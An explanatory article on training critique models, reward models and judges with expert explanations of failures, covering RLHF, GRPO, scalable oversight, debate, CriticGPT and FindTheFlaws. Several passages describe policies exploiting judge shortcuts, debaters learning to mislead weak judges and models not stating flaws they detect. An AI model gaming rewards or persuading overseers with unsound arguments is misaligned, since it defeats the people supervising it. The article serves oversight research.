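# Expert explanations of model failures as training data for critique models, reward models and evaluators

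## What an explanation of a failure adds to a verdict

When an AI model gives a bad answer, an expert can just mark it wrong or can also write down where it fails and why. The mark alone is a verdict, a judgment that an answer is correct or flawed, or that one of two answers is better. The written account is an expert explanation, which papers also call a human critique or a rationale. Researchers use expert explanations to train critique models, which write critiques describing the faults in an answer, and reward models, which provide the rewards used to train another model. They also use the explanations to check whether an evaluator that rejected an answer identified what was actually wrong with it.

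Suppose a coat costs £80 after a 20% discount, and someone asks a language model what it cost before the sale. The model answers, "20% of 80 is 16, so the coat cost £96." The correct answer is £100.

Suppose a coat costs £80 after a 20% discount, and a model gives its original price as £96. From the verdict "wrong" alone, a learner can rule out £96 but can't tell whether the fault is in the arithmetic, the method or the wording. Locating the mistake in "20% of 80" narrows the search but can still mislead, because 20% of 80 is 16. The cause of the mistake is that the shop took 20% off the original price, while the model calculated 20% of the sale price. A learner who understands this can also work back from a price that includes sales tax, where the same confusion can arise. The suggested repair "divide 80 by 0.8" gives the right price for this coat, but a learner who isn't given the cause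 may only copy the calculation.

### Reward models, judges and policies

Most experiments with such explanations belong to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for shaping a language model with people's judgments. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the basic recipe into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow users' requests. Second, they collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which scores or ranks answers. Third, the language model, called the policy at this stage, answers a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the developers adjust the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

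The first step uses supervised fine-tuning, in which the model sees a prompt and a finished answer and learns to predict that answer piece by piece. The last step uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and receives a reward for each. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, describes both methods with one formula. Each update changes the probability of some text, and a coefficient sets the direction and size of the change. In supervised fine-tuning the coefficient is 1 for every example, so the model imitates everything in the dataset equally, including mistakes. In reinforcement learning the coefficient depends on the reward and can be negative.

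The usual reward model is scalar: a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers train it with the Bradley-Terry model of preference, in which the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the reward model scores the £100 answer 2 and the £96 answer 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that people prefer the £100 answer. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the answer people chose. If they chose the £100 answer, the loss is 0.31. With the scores swapped it would be 1.31, so reducing the loss raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other.

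This loss doesn't include the reason for the preference. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that a scalar model therefore has to infer from patterns across many comparisons which qualities mattered. If the preferred answers in a dataset tend to be detailed and polite, the model may score answers higher for detail and politeness even where these are irrelevant. In mathematics, it may score a solution on how thorough it looks.

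A judge is a model that writes a critique and then gives a verdict. When it supplies rewards for training, researchers call it a generative reward model. The simplest kind needs no special training. A developer gives a language model the question, two answers and an instruction to compare them and explain its choice. The developer can then read the judge's reasons, and the judge can weigh accuracy heavily in one case and tone in another.

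But written reasons do not necessarily improve verdicts. Lambert notes that generative reward models tend to score lower than scalar ones on the standard tests. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, three scalar models with about 8 billion parameters averaged 66% to 69% accuracy, while two judges with 7 billion parameters averaged 58% to 59%. Judges with 32 billion parameters reached 70%, close to the 72% of a scalar model more than twice their size.

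Some designs combine verdicts with explanations. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, attached model-written critiques to about 5,000 human comparisons and trained scalar reward models on the result. They estimated that one high-quality critique was worth roughly 40 plain comparisons, but the benefit depended on both the critiques and the reward model. For a reward model built on a small Llama 2 model, critiques by GPT-4 Turbo raised accuracy on reasoning questions from 55% to 75%, while critiques by a weak chat model lowered it to 43%. For a reward model built on Command R, a larger, already fine-tuned model, even GPT-4 Turbo's critiques reduced accuracy on most of the tests. These results suggest that critiques help a reward model when they supply something it lacks.

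### GRPO with four outputs

Several of the 2026 experiments on judges use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* introduced. The older standard, PPO, trains a second large model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. It samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares each output's reward with the average of the group:

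advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes an output more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The full algorithm also limits the size of each step and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

Suppose developers use GRPO to train a judge. The prompt contains the coat question and the two answers, £96 and £100, and the reward is 1 for choosing £100 and 0 for choosing £96. The judge produces four outputs:

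| Reason in the output | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The £96 answer takes the percentage of the wrong price | £100 | 1 | +1 |
| The £100 answer has a neater layout | £100 | 1 | +1 |
| The £96 answer shows its working | £96 | 0 | −1 |
| The £96 answer is closer to the sale price | £96 | 0 | −1 |

The numbers are round because the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. This form of GRPO assigns the same advantage to every piece of text in an output, including both the remark about layout and the correct diagnosis.

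If all four outputs had chosen £100, every advantage would have been zero. *RePO* (2025), a paper on a variant of GRPO, describes this as a common drawback of the algorithm, because a group with identical rewards contributes little or nothing to learning. A judge trained this way therefore learns nothing about its reasons from a prompt on which all its verdicts are right, however much those reasons differ in quality.

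### Why a right verdict can reward a bad reason

The table shows a small example of a general problem with outcome-only training, in which developers reward a judge for correct verdicts whatever reasons it gives. Wang and colleagues argue that because a comparison has only two possible verdicts, a judge with no idea what is wrong with an answer will still be right half the time. They contrast this with a mathematics problem with a vast number of possible answers, where a model that reaches the correct one has most likely reasoned correctly.

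As a hypothetical example, suppose a model finds the real solution or the real fault in half of its attempts and guesses blindly in the rest. With two possible verdicts, it is right 75% of the time, and a third of those successes are luck. With a thousand equally likely answers, only about one success in a thousand is luck. In general, if s is the share of attempts in which the model truly finds the answer and k is the number of equally likely options, the lucky share of its successes is (1 − s) / (1 − s + ks).

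Mathematics also has guessable questions, such as true-or-false and multiple-choice problems. Wang and colleagues point out that developers can drop these or turn them into fill-in-the-blank questions. But a comparison between two answers always has two possible outcomes, so it remains guessable.

Lucky guesses are the smaller problem for outcome-only training. A judge that picks at random is wrong as often as it is right, so over many comparisons its rewards do not favour any particular bad reason. Sound reasons lead to correct verdicts more often, so training can still improve the judge, though luck makes the signal noisier and learning slower. Shortcuts are worse because they beat chance. If the longer answer is better in 70% of a dataset's comparisons, a judge that always picks the answer for its length is rewarded 70% of the time, and training reinforces the shortcut.

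*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user writes that a presentation went terribly. One reply sympathises and adds a short bulleted list of advice, while the other lectures on the amygdala and recommends more practice. The judge correctly picks the sympathetic reply but gives the bulleted list as its reason. Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness, meaning a correct verdict whose reasons do not match the reference explanation that researchers use to score critiques. Wang and colleagues found that 20% to 30% of correct verdicts came with flawed critiques.

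A reward model needs sound reasons as well as correct rankings, because the answers it ranks change during training as the policy moves towards whatever earns reward. A judge that credits bullet points will go on crediting them after the policy has learned to produce them without sympathy, and its verdicts will then be wrong too. Lai and colleagues offer this to explain why two judges with nearly equal accuracy on standard tests can produce policies of very different quality.

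### Three uses of an explanation

The most direct way to use expert explanations is to fine-tune a model on flawed answers paired with their explanations, so that it learns to write similar critiques. Expert explanations are scarce, so many teams use critiques written by models instead. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, had a language model write several critiques of each answer, each with a score from 1 to 10. They kept the comparisons in which the average scores agreed with people's preference, then had the model summarise or rank the remaining critiques. Agreement with the verdict is a weak filter, because a critique of the coat answer can have a suitably low score even if its complaint is about the layout.

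An explanation can also serve as a standard for scoring critiques. The judge writes its own critique, and another model, the meta-judge, scores how well it matches the expert's. This score becomes a critique reward, which reflects the quality of the judge's reasons. If the correct diagnosis in the table received one extra point, the four rewards would be 2, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages about +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. The remark about layout would still be reinforced, but far less than the diagnosis. Unlike imitation, this method lets the judge use its own words. However, an expert rarely lists every fault, and a judge that names a real fault the expert left out may be scored as if it were mistaken.

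The 2026 studies differ over where the standard for a good explanation should come from. Wang and colleagues compare a judge's main arguments with those in human critiques. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, break human explanations into checklists of separate reasons, and Lai and colleagues have a stronger model write the reference explanations. Part of the disagreement is about cost. Wang, Wang and colleagues regard human critiques as expensive and hard to collect at scale. Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that dataset builders already have cause to request explanations, because people who must justify a preference tend to judge more carefully. They see little added burden beyond asking annotators to organise their reasons. Both can be right, because the second argument applies to new datasets and most existing ones contain only verdicts.

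Finally, explanations can help human overseers. When a person gives the verdict, a model's critique can point out a fault they might have missed. Expert explanations supply training examples for the critique model, and researchers can use them to check whether the faults it points out are real. The critique's usefulness also depends on the reader, who may be unable to follow an accurate critique if it is too technical, or may be persuaded by a mistaken one.

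### Scalable oversight

Helping human overseers is one approach to scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people or weaker models supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. The supervision can take the form of labels, rewards or critiques. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats it as the problem of getting a reliable training reward when human supervision is scarce, limited or less capable than the system being supervised. The work remains largely experimental, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

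The problem is awkward to study because somebody has to know the right answer. Bowman and colleagues use a design called sandwiching, with tasks where the model does better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts check the result only at the end. In a simplified trial with multiple-choice questions, the researchers used an existing answer key instead of experts. Participants who could chat with an unreliable assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The scores count correct answers and do not measure whether anyone understood why the rejected options were wrong.

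Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, consider this a gap across the field. Most studies have tested whether an oversight method leads a judge to the correct yes-or-no decision about a solution. Far fewer have checked whether a judge who rejects a flawed solution has identified the actual flaw. Without that information, they argue, there is less reason to expect a method to work on other problems. Someone who rejects the £96 answer because it looks too short may accept a longer answer with the same mistake.

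Recchia and colleagues argue that expert explanations would help researchers work out why a judge makes mistakes in a debate. In a debate, two AI models argue over an answer in front of a less capable judge, on the theory that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. If the judge's accuracy falls as the questions get harder, the judge may be struggling to follow sound arguments, or the debaters may have found that convincing but unsound arguments now win. In the second case, training the debaters on the judge's decisions would teach them to mislead. The drop in accuracy could look the same in both cases. With an expert's account of the real flaw in each solution, researchers could check whether the debaters were pointing to that flaw or had persuaded the judge with something else.

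## OpenAI's critique models: people insert bugs and describe them

Two OpenAI studies started the practice of training critique models on people's written accounts of failures. In the first, from 2022, contractors described the flaws they found in summaries, and a model learned to write similar criticisms. In the second, from 2024, contractors inserted bugs into code and explained each one. The resulting model, CriticGPT, learned from comparisons that each involved at least one known fault.

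### Learning to criticise by imitation

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues chose summarising one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story, as a task that people can check. Contractors read a passage and several model-written answers to questions about it, then listed the flaws in each answer, starting with the most serious. Each critique had to make a single, specific point. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the setting is a video game.

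The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to train a model to predict the contractor's critique from a passage, a question and a flawed answer. About 15,000 of the training critiques concerned summaries of this kind, and another 19,000 came from related tasks. The same model also learned to write answers, to predict whether an answer had any flaw, and to predict whether people would find a critique valid and helpful. Because it was trained on all these tasks, it could use the same knowledge to criticise answers as to write them.

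Contractors found the model's critiques helpful more often than a general instruction-following model's, but much less often than people's. The main experiment tested whether the model could still point out flaws that people missed.

### Eight critiques or none

Saunders and colleagues asked contractors to write as many different critiques of a summary as they could. Half worked alone. The other half saw up to eight critiques written by the model, sorted by how helpful the model predicted they would be, and could adopt any of them with a click and edit the wording. The summaries came from the model, from people who did the task honestly, and from people who deliberately wrote misleading summaries with hard-to-spot flaws.

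Contractors with the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws. On model-written summaries, the critiques raised the share in which contractors found any flaw from 54% to 78%, and lowered the average rating they gave from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the additional flaws were minor, though contractors also found more major and critical ones. In an earlier trial, contractors working alone found 0.74 flaws per answer, compared with 1.06 when they had four model critiques and 1.31 when they had eight. They took about six minutes in each case.

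Contractors with help could have listed more flaws simply by accepting any critique that sounded plausible, and they edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted. The misleading summaries can be used to test this, because their writers recorded the flaw they planted. Contractors found the planted flaw 27% of the time when working alone and 45% of the time with help. The writers also judged whether each critique was valid, and accepted 73% of those written alone and 71% of those written with help. Since contractors with help wrote more critiques, the number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96.

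The evidence that critiques improve verdicts is weaker. Before settling on flaw-finding, the researchers tried to show that critiques help a person pick the better of two answers, using the joint opinion of five unassisted people as ground truth. Human-written critiques improved accuracy, but the effect of model-written critiques was too small to distinguish from noise.

### The gap between detecting a flaw and stating it

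A model may predict that an answer is flawed but fail to describe the flaw. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to the same question and chose between them in two ways. The first used the model's own prediction of whether each answer was flawed. The second used critiques. The model criticised both answers, a person judged how valid and severe the critiques were, and the researchers chose the answer with the less damaging critique. If the model could state every flaw it detected, the answers chosen using critiques should have been at least as good as those chosen using its predictions.

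OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) found that on summaries, the model's predictions picked better answers than its critiques did, and that the gap stayed about the same size in larger models. It took this as a sign that models know about problems they "can't or don't articulate".

Saunders and colleagues suggest a less worrying explanation for part of the gap, which is that the model may recognise the writing style of a contractor whose answers are often flawed. It could then correctly predict that an answer is flawed without identifying the flaw, and so have nothing to report in a critique. The gap also varied by task. It appeared in a logic puzzle, but on the addition and reading comprehension tasks the critiques did better than the predictions, probably because an automatic checker discarded invalid critiques.

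A model trained to imitate contractors is unlikely to write a critique that no contractor would have written. Reinforcement learning can overcome this limit, but someone then has to decide which critiques are good.

### How contractors made the training data for CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, turned to Python code that ChatGPT had written in answer to real requests. Their contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python. For most of the training data, a contractor went through these steps:

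1. The contractor edits ChatGPT's code to introduce a subtle bug. In the paper's illustration, the request is for a function that makes a list of n empty lists. The original code makes n separate lists. The altered code repeats the same list n times, so a change to one changes them all.
2. The contractor writes an explanation of the bug, as if they had caught it while reviewing a colleague's code.
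3. The contractor runs a critique model on the altered code and checks that it misses the bug in at least one of three attempts. If the model finds the bug too easily, the contractor makes it harder.
4. The contractor compares four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from their own explanation. They score each from 1 to 7 on several questions, such as whether it mentions the inserted bug, misses another severe problem or invents one, and then on overall quality.

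The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train a GPT-4 model to write critiques that the reward model scores highly. Judging by their token counts, the dataset has about 7,300 altered problems, each with a written explanation, and about 5,700 unaltered ones.

Here the contractor uses their own explanation as a reference for judging the models' critiques, whereas in the 2022 study the model was meant to copy the contractor's text.

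### What an inserted bug settles

Without an inserted bug, the same comparison is harder to judge. One critique might claim that the code misuses an obscure library, while another doesn't mention the library. A contractor who doesn't know the library can't tell whether the claimed bug is real or whether the second critique leaves anything out, and may choose the critique that reads better. The code may also have no serious bug, in which case the comparison teaches little about finding one.

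A contractor who has just inserted a bug knows where the code fails and why. They only have to check whether each critique mentions the problem, which is much easier than finding a bug or verifying a claim about one.

McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed more about whether a critique caught the known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints. They also agreed more about which critique was better overall when they had a bug description to refer to. When the researchers trained critics only on comparisons of unaltered code, the critics did far worse on both natural and inserted bugs. GPT-4 graded that test, so the result carries less weight than the human evaluations. The researchers suspect that disagreement among the contractors produced a poor reward model.

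The inserted bugs provide only partial ground truth, because the original code may contain other bugs, and critiques that report those are as hard to check as before. Contractors tended to score their own explanations higher than independent raters did, but they sometimes found a model's critique more helpful.

The researchers also used inserted bugs to compare what models can detect with what they state in critiques. They trained classifiers to predict whether someone had tampered with a piece of code, then took the 10% of cases in which the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. Critics still caught the inserted bug in about 54% of these cases, so a classifier's score is a poor measure of everything a model can detect. In 2022, by contrast, the model's predictions had picked up problems that its critiques left out.

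### Thoroughness and invented bugs

A critic can raise its chances of identifying the real bug by making more complaints. Some of these will be nitpicks (accurate but trivial points), and others will be hallucinated bugs (problems that do not exist). Both waste the reader's time, and a hallucinated bug can lead a person to mark down good code.

In one of the paper's examples, a user wants a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's location begins with those characters. CriticGPT correctly points out that this is insecure, since a file in a folder called "/safedir-old" would also pass. It also objects that the function opens files only for reading and prints error messages, but McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT overstates how serious these problems are. At least one of the bugs CriticGPT reports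 in a short encryption program does not exist.

To control the balance, the researchers added a search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search. A critique consists of quotations from the code, each followed by a comment. The procedure makes the critic start a quotation, so that it has to comment on something, and samples four continuations. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, makes the critic start another quotation in each, and carries on for four rounds. From the 28 critiques this produces, it picks the one with the highest value of

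reward-model score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.5. With a length bonus of 0.1 per comment, the totals are 1.2 and 1.0, so the short critique ranks higher. With a bonus of 0.3, they are 1.6 and 2.0, so the long one does. Developers can change the bonus without retraining the critic. The settings the researchers tried gave between two and five comments on average, and the standard version of CriticGPT makes four.

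Both the search and the training contribute to CriticGPT's performance. Reinforcement learning alone produced a cautious critic that made fewer false complaints but could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT on natural bugs. When the researchers applied the same search and reward model to ChatGPT, its critiques became more thorough but still contained too many false complaints to match CriticGPT.

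Nobody knows which setting is best for training. McAleese and colleagues did not test this because they would have had to collect a separate set of human ratings at each setting and train a policy on each set, which they considered too expensive.

### Results on inserted and natural bugs

The researchers tested CriticGPT on inserted bugs held out from training and on natural bugs. The natural bugs came from ChatGPT answers that a contractor had already rated low, with a clear explanation. For comparison, other contractors wrote critiques of the same code by hand. They could run the code and look things up, and took a median of about 50 minutes per example.

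On inserted bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time, and CriticGPT caught far more of the bugs. ChatGPT, with only a prompt asking for a critique, also caught more than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' weaker results mainly to shorter reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular libraries, and lastly to the difficulty of the bugs. OpenAI employed these contractors to rate ChatGPT's code, so they are the right comparison for that job, but they don't represent the best human reviewers.

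By a rough extrapolation, ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many inserted bugs as the trained critic caught without search.

The margins were smaller on natural bugs:

| Comparison on natural bugs | How often raters preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a contractor alone | 62.8% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT against a contractor alone | 60.4% |
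| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% |

Two of these preference rates round to 63%, so the same number appears in two different claims. The 63% in the paper's abstract compares model critiques with human ones. The 63% in OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), compares CriticGPT with ChatGPT. Both rates measure preference between whole critiques, so a preferred critique could still contain a false claim.

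McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic, without search, on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code. Whenever the critic reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave a similarly poor rating 6% of the time.

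The critic had already selected the answers in the 24% group as suspicious, while the 6% comes from a replication without that selection. The difference therefore reflects both how well the critic picks out suspicious answers and how well it shows people what is wrong with them. The reviewers may also have accepted some mistaken critiques, since nobody had an independent record of the faults. Even so, the critic found hundreds of errors in data that OpenAI was using to train ChatGPT.

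### People working with the critic

In another arm of the study, contractors started from a critique written by CriticGPT. They often deleted some of its comments and kept others unchanged, and less often added their own.

These pairs wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone. Their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's, but contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs. Contractors working alone invented the fewest bugs. The person's main contribution was therefore to filter the critic's complaints. For a given level of comprehensiveness, the pairs made fewer false complaints than CriticGPT could at any setting of the search.

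The filter is imperfect because trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a hallucinated bug, as OpenAI acknowledged. Later experiments with other tasks and participants look more closely at when people accept a mistaken critique.

McAleese and colleagues did not test whether ChatGPT improves when its trainers use the critic. They assumed that catching more bugs leads to better ratings and then to a better policy, but warned that a critic may replace people's scattered mistakes with consistent ones of its own. A policy can learn to exploit a consistent mistake, just as it can exploit a judge's shortcut.

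### Do inserted bugs resemble natural ones?

McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the bugs people insert on purpose differ considerably from the ones language models produce by accident. In their data, inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find. A critic trained on inserted bugs could learn to find them and still be poor at finding accidental ones.

Training on inserted bugs helped the critics with natural bugs too. The fairest test compares CriticGPT with a version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount of training on ordinary data. On natural bugs, CriticGPT without search was more thorough and less prone to false complaints. Critics trained without any inserted bugs did badly on natural ones too.

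The critic's advantage over the full ChatGPT was larger on inserted bugs than on natural ones. The researchers concluded that the critic had learned to leave out many types of error that contractors rarely inserted. The search partly made up for this by making the critic write more comments.

The test set of natural bugs also has a weakness, because it contains only bugs that a contractor had already caught, and a critic is meant to find the ones that people miss. The "flawless" answers are a closer test of that, because a first contractor had found nothing wrong with them, but the researchers had no ground truth for them.

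One experiment tested critiques on natural errors in solutions to hard programming contest problems, with automatic tests as ground truth. The researchers sampled many ChatGPT solutions and paired ones that passed the tests with ones that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which solution in a pair was correct, without running the code. Critiques of both solutions did not help them significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspect the comparison was unfair to the critic, because they had sampled a great many solutions to find convincing failures but gave the critic only one attempt at each. They also used an early critic without the search. Still, a policy trained on human approval would tend to produce convincing failures, so this result bears most directly on scalable oversight.

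The evidence supports training critics on inserted bugs to find ordinary mistakes in short programs. It does not establish that these critics help with natural errors that are hard for people to see. McAleese and colleagues proposed training models to insert the bugs, hoping these would look more like a model's own mistakes. Another option is to collect solutions that are already wrong and have experts describe the errors, as in parts of *FindTheFlaws*.

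### Code reviewers in real use

When OpenAI announced CriticGPT in June 2024, it said it was starting to add similar models to the process trainers use to rate ChatGPT's answers. Its reports from 2025 and 2026 mostly describe another use, in which a model reviews pull requests (proposed changes to software) before engineers accept them.

OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) presented GPT-5-Codex, a coding model with specific training in code review. It can search the whole project and run the code and its tests to check a suspicion, whereas CriticGPT saw only a question and a short piece of code. Experienced engineers rated its comments on recent changes to open-source projects and found that they were wrong or unimportant less often than GPT-5's.

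Maja Trębacz, who designed CriticGPT's search procedure, also worked on the new reviewer. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) credits CriticGPT with shaping its methods but calls CriticGPT unsuitable for deployment. The paper does not say whether the new reviewer was trained on people's written explanations.

Their main lesson concerns false alarms, because engineers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They therefore accept that the reviewer will miss some bugs, and want it to make the comments with the highest value of

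P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that catching a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment with a 90% chance of being right then saves 54 − 5 − 1 = 48 minutes on average. One with a 15% chance loses 4.5 minutes, since 9 − 5 − 8.5 = −4.5. Even a correct comment loses three minutes if it points out a typo and saves only two minutes before checking time is subtracted.

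Trębacz and colleagues reverse the priorities for automated checks used to train a coding model, which they say should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if that means more false alarms. These checks can also use information about the task that a deployed reviewer doesn't have. The team keeps the training checks separate from the deployed reviewer, partly because a coding model trained to satisfy one checker may pick up habits that make its code harder to review.

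By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. Inside the company, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This is good evidence that engineers find the comments worth acting on. But an author may make a harmless change to satisfy a mistaken comment, and the figure doesn't account for bugs the reviewer missed.

The same underlying model writes and reviews code, so it might overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes. Developers acted on 46% of its comments on code written entirely by Codex and 53% of those on code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues take this to mean that the reviewer is about as effective on both. In a separate test, however, it found a smaller share of the bugs in Codex's code than in people's, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster when it had less computing time. Like CriticGPT's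 set of natural bugs, this test included only bugs that people had already identified.

In a talk with the same title as the article, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz presented the code reviewer as scalable oversight in practice, covering all of OpenAI's internal pull requests. *Comprehension Audits* found no documented use of scalable oversight in production at leading companies. The two claims are consistent only if a reviewer that comments on code does not count as scalable oversight. Trębacz also warned that developers may rely on the reviewer too much, for instance by taking a review without comments as proof that the code is safe.

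Inserted bugs remain useful for testing. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* reports that a model that looks for security holes detected 92% of a mixture of known vulnerabilities and ones that people or programs had inserted deliberately. The announcement doesn't give separate rates for the two kinds, so the objection about inserted bugs applies here too. By March 2026 the product had been renamed Codex Security. *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that during testing the rate of false positives fell by more than half, and the rate of findings with exaggerated severity by more than 90%.

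Engineers' explanations can also be used without training a model. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) describes how teams can write down the warnings that experienced reviewers keep repeating, such as why not to rename a message that another program listens for. Codex reads these rules along with the code. In OpenAI's tests, it found 98% of the violations it was supposed to report, compared with 58.3% without the rules. The tests also included harmless changes, because broad rules easily led to unnecessary comments.

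Srikanth still describes the product as an additional reviewer, and leaves tests and required approvals to stop bad changes. Two months later, Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers' code* (2026) suggested a stronger role within the company. When an AI reviewer can block code, a false alarm can delay an engineer's work as well as waste their time.

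## FindTheFlaws: testing critics against experts' descriptions of errors

OpenAI could check CriticGPT's critiques of inserted bugs because a contractor had written down what each bug was. FindTheFlaws extends this kind of check to medicine, science, mathematics, law and other subjects. It consists of five datasets of long answers, some correct and some flawed, with experts' notes on where the flawed ones go wrong. Recchia and colleagues released it in 2025, and the AAAI conference published the paper in March 2026.

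### The five datasets

| Dataset | Contents | Source of the flaws | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Solutions to medical exam questions chosen to be hard for models | Models' own mistakes, which clinicians described | 319 solutions |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Step-by-step solutions to difficult science questions | Experts wrote the flawed solutions | 396 solutions |
| Modified TheoremQA | Step-by-step solutions to problems that require a theorem | Models wrote the flawed solutions | 190 solutions |
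| Python650 | Arguments for and against proposed solutions to programming problems | Models wrote the arguments and experts annotated them | 1,296 arguments |
| CELS | Solutions on US law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language | Models wrote the solutions and experts judged every sentence | 452 solutions with 4,843 sentences |

Experts also checked whether the questions were unambiguous. They approved all the TheoremQA items and nearly all the science and programming ones, but only 222 of the 319 medical solutions and 120 of the 192 Lojban ones. The tests use only the approved items.

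Models made the errors in Adversarial MedQA without being asked to. In other parts of the collection, models or experts wrote flaws on purpose, and experts reviewed the models' attempts and sometimes rewrote them. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that such errors may differ from those of a deceptive model, or of a model that has learned to win debates.

### Naming the same error as the expert

The model under test is given a question and a proposed solution, labels the solution correct or flawed, and lists any errors. The researchers score this output on two tasks. The match task checks the verdict. The error-grading task applies only to flawed solutions and checks whether the model identified the same error as the expert. A critique of the £96 coat answer consisting only of "the price should be £100" would pass the match task but fail the error-grading task.

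Another model grades the critique's account of the error by deciding whether it is equivalent to the expert's description. For the science and theorem questions, the critique has to identify the first error in the solution. For the medical questions, it has to match the main annotator's description, even when several clinicians wrote descriptions. In CELS, the model makes the comparison sentence by sentence.

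The grader was a Claude Sonnet model (named as version 3.5 in the paper, but with the identifier of version 3.7). Recchia and colleagues warn that it may favour certain ways of describing an error. *CoBG* (2026), a study of board-game rulebooks, gives some idea of how reliable such a grader is. Three experienced players re-judged 200 of that study's model grader's decisions, and their majority vote agreed with the grader 86.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. A grader that reliable can compare critics whose scores are far apart, but small differences between them may come from its mistakes.

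*Tampered ML* (2026), which plants flaws in designs for machine-learning research, has a much stricter rule for what counts as "equivalent". A single point in the critique must identify the changed element, what it was changed to, and why the change causes a problem. In the coat example, "the answer mishandles the 20%" would identify only the element. "It takes 20% of £80" adds what the answer did with it, and "but the shop took 20% off the original price" adds the reason. A critic also gets no credit for proposing a repair that would put the flaw back.

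*Tampered ML* also has a category for critiques that find a different but plausible flaw. The error-grading task in FindTheFlaws has no such category, so a critique gets no credit for finding a real error that the expert didn't record.

### Models and experts compared

Recchia and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Opus 4 and Llama 3.3 70B. This table gives the score of the best model on each task beside the expert baseline:

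| Dataset | Verdict, best model | Verdict, baseline | Naming the error, best model | Naming the error, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 0.937 | 0.548 | 0.804 | 0.344 |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 0.799 | – | 0.691 | 0.785* |
| Modified TheoremQA | 0.872 | – | 0.874 | 0.905* |
| Python650 arguments | 0.970 | 0.890 | 0.768 | 0.596 |
| Python650, right conclusion but faulty reasoning | – | – | 0.401 | 0.264 |
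| CELS Law | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.819 | 0.587 |
| CELS Lojban | 0.903 | 0.921 | 0.866 | 0.867 |
| CELS Surgery | 0.936 | 0.940 | 0.819 | 0.846 |

*These two baselines come from o3 with the correct solution in hand, not from a person.

The error-naming scores are simple percentages, so the best model named the expert's error in 80.4% of the flawed medical solutions. The verdict scores are F1 scores:

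F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

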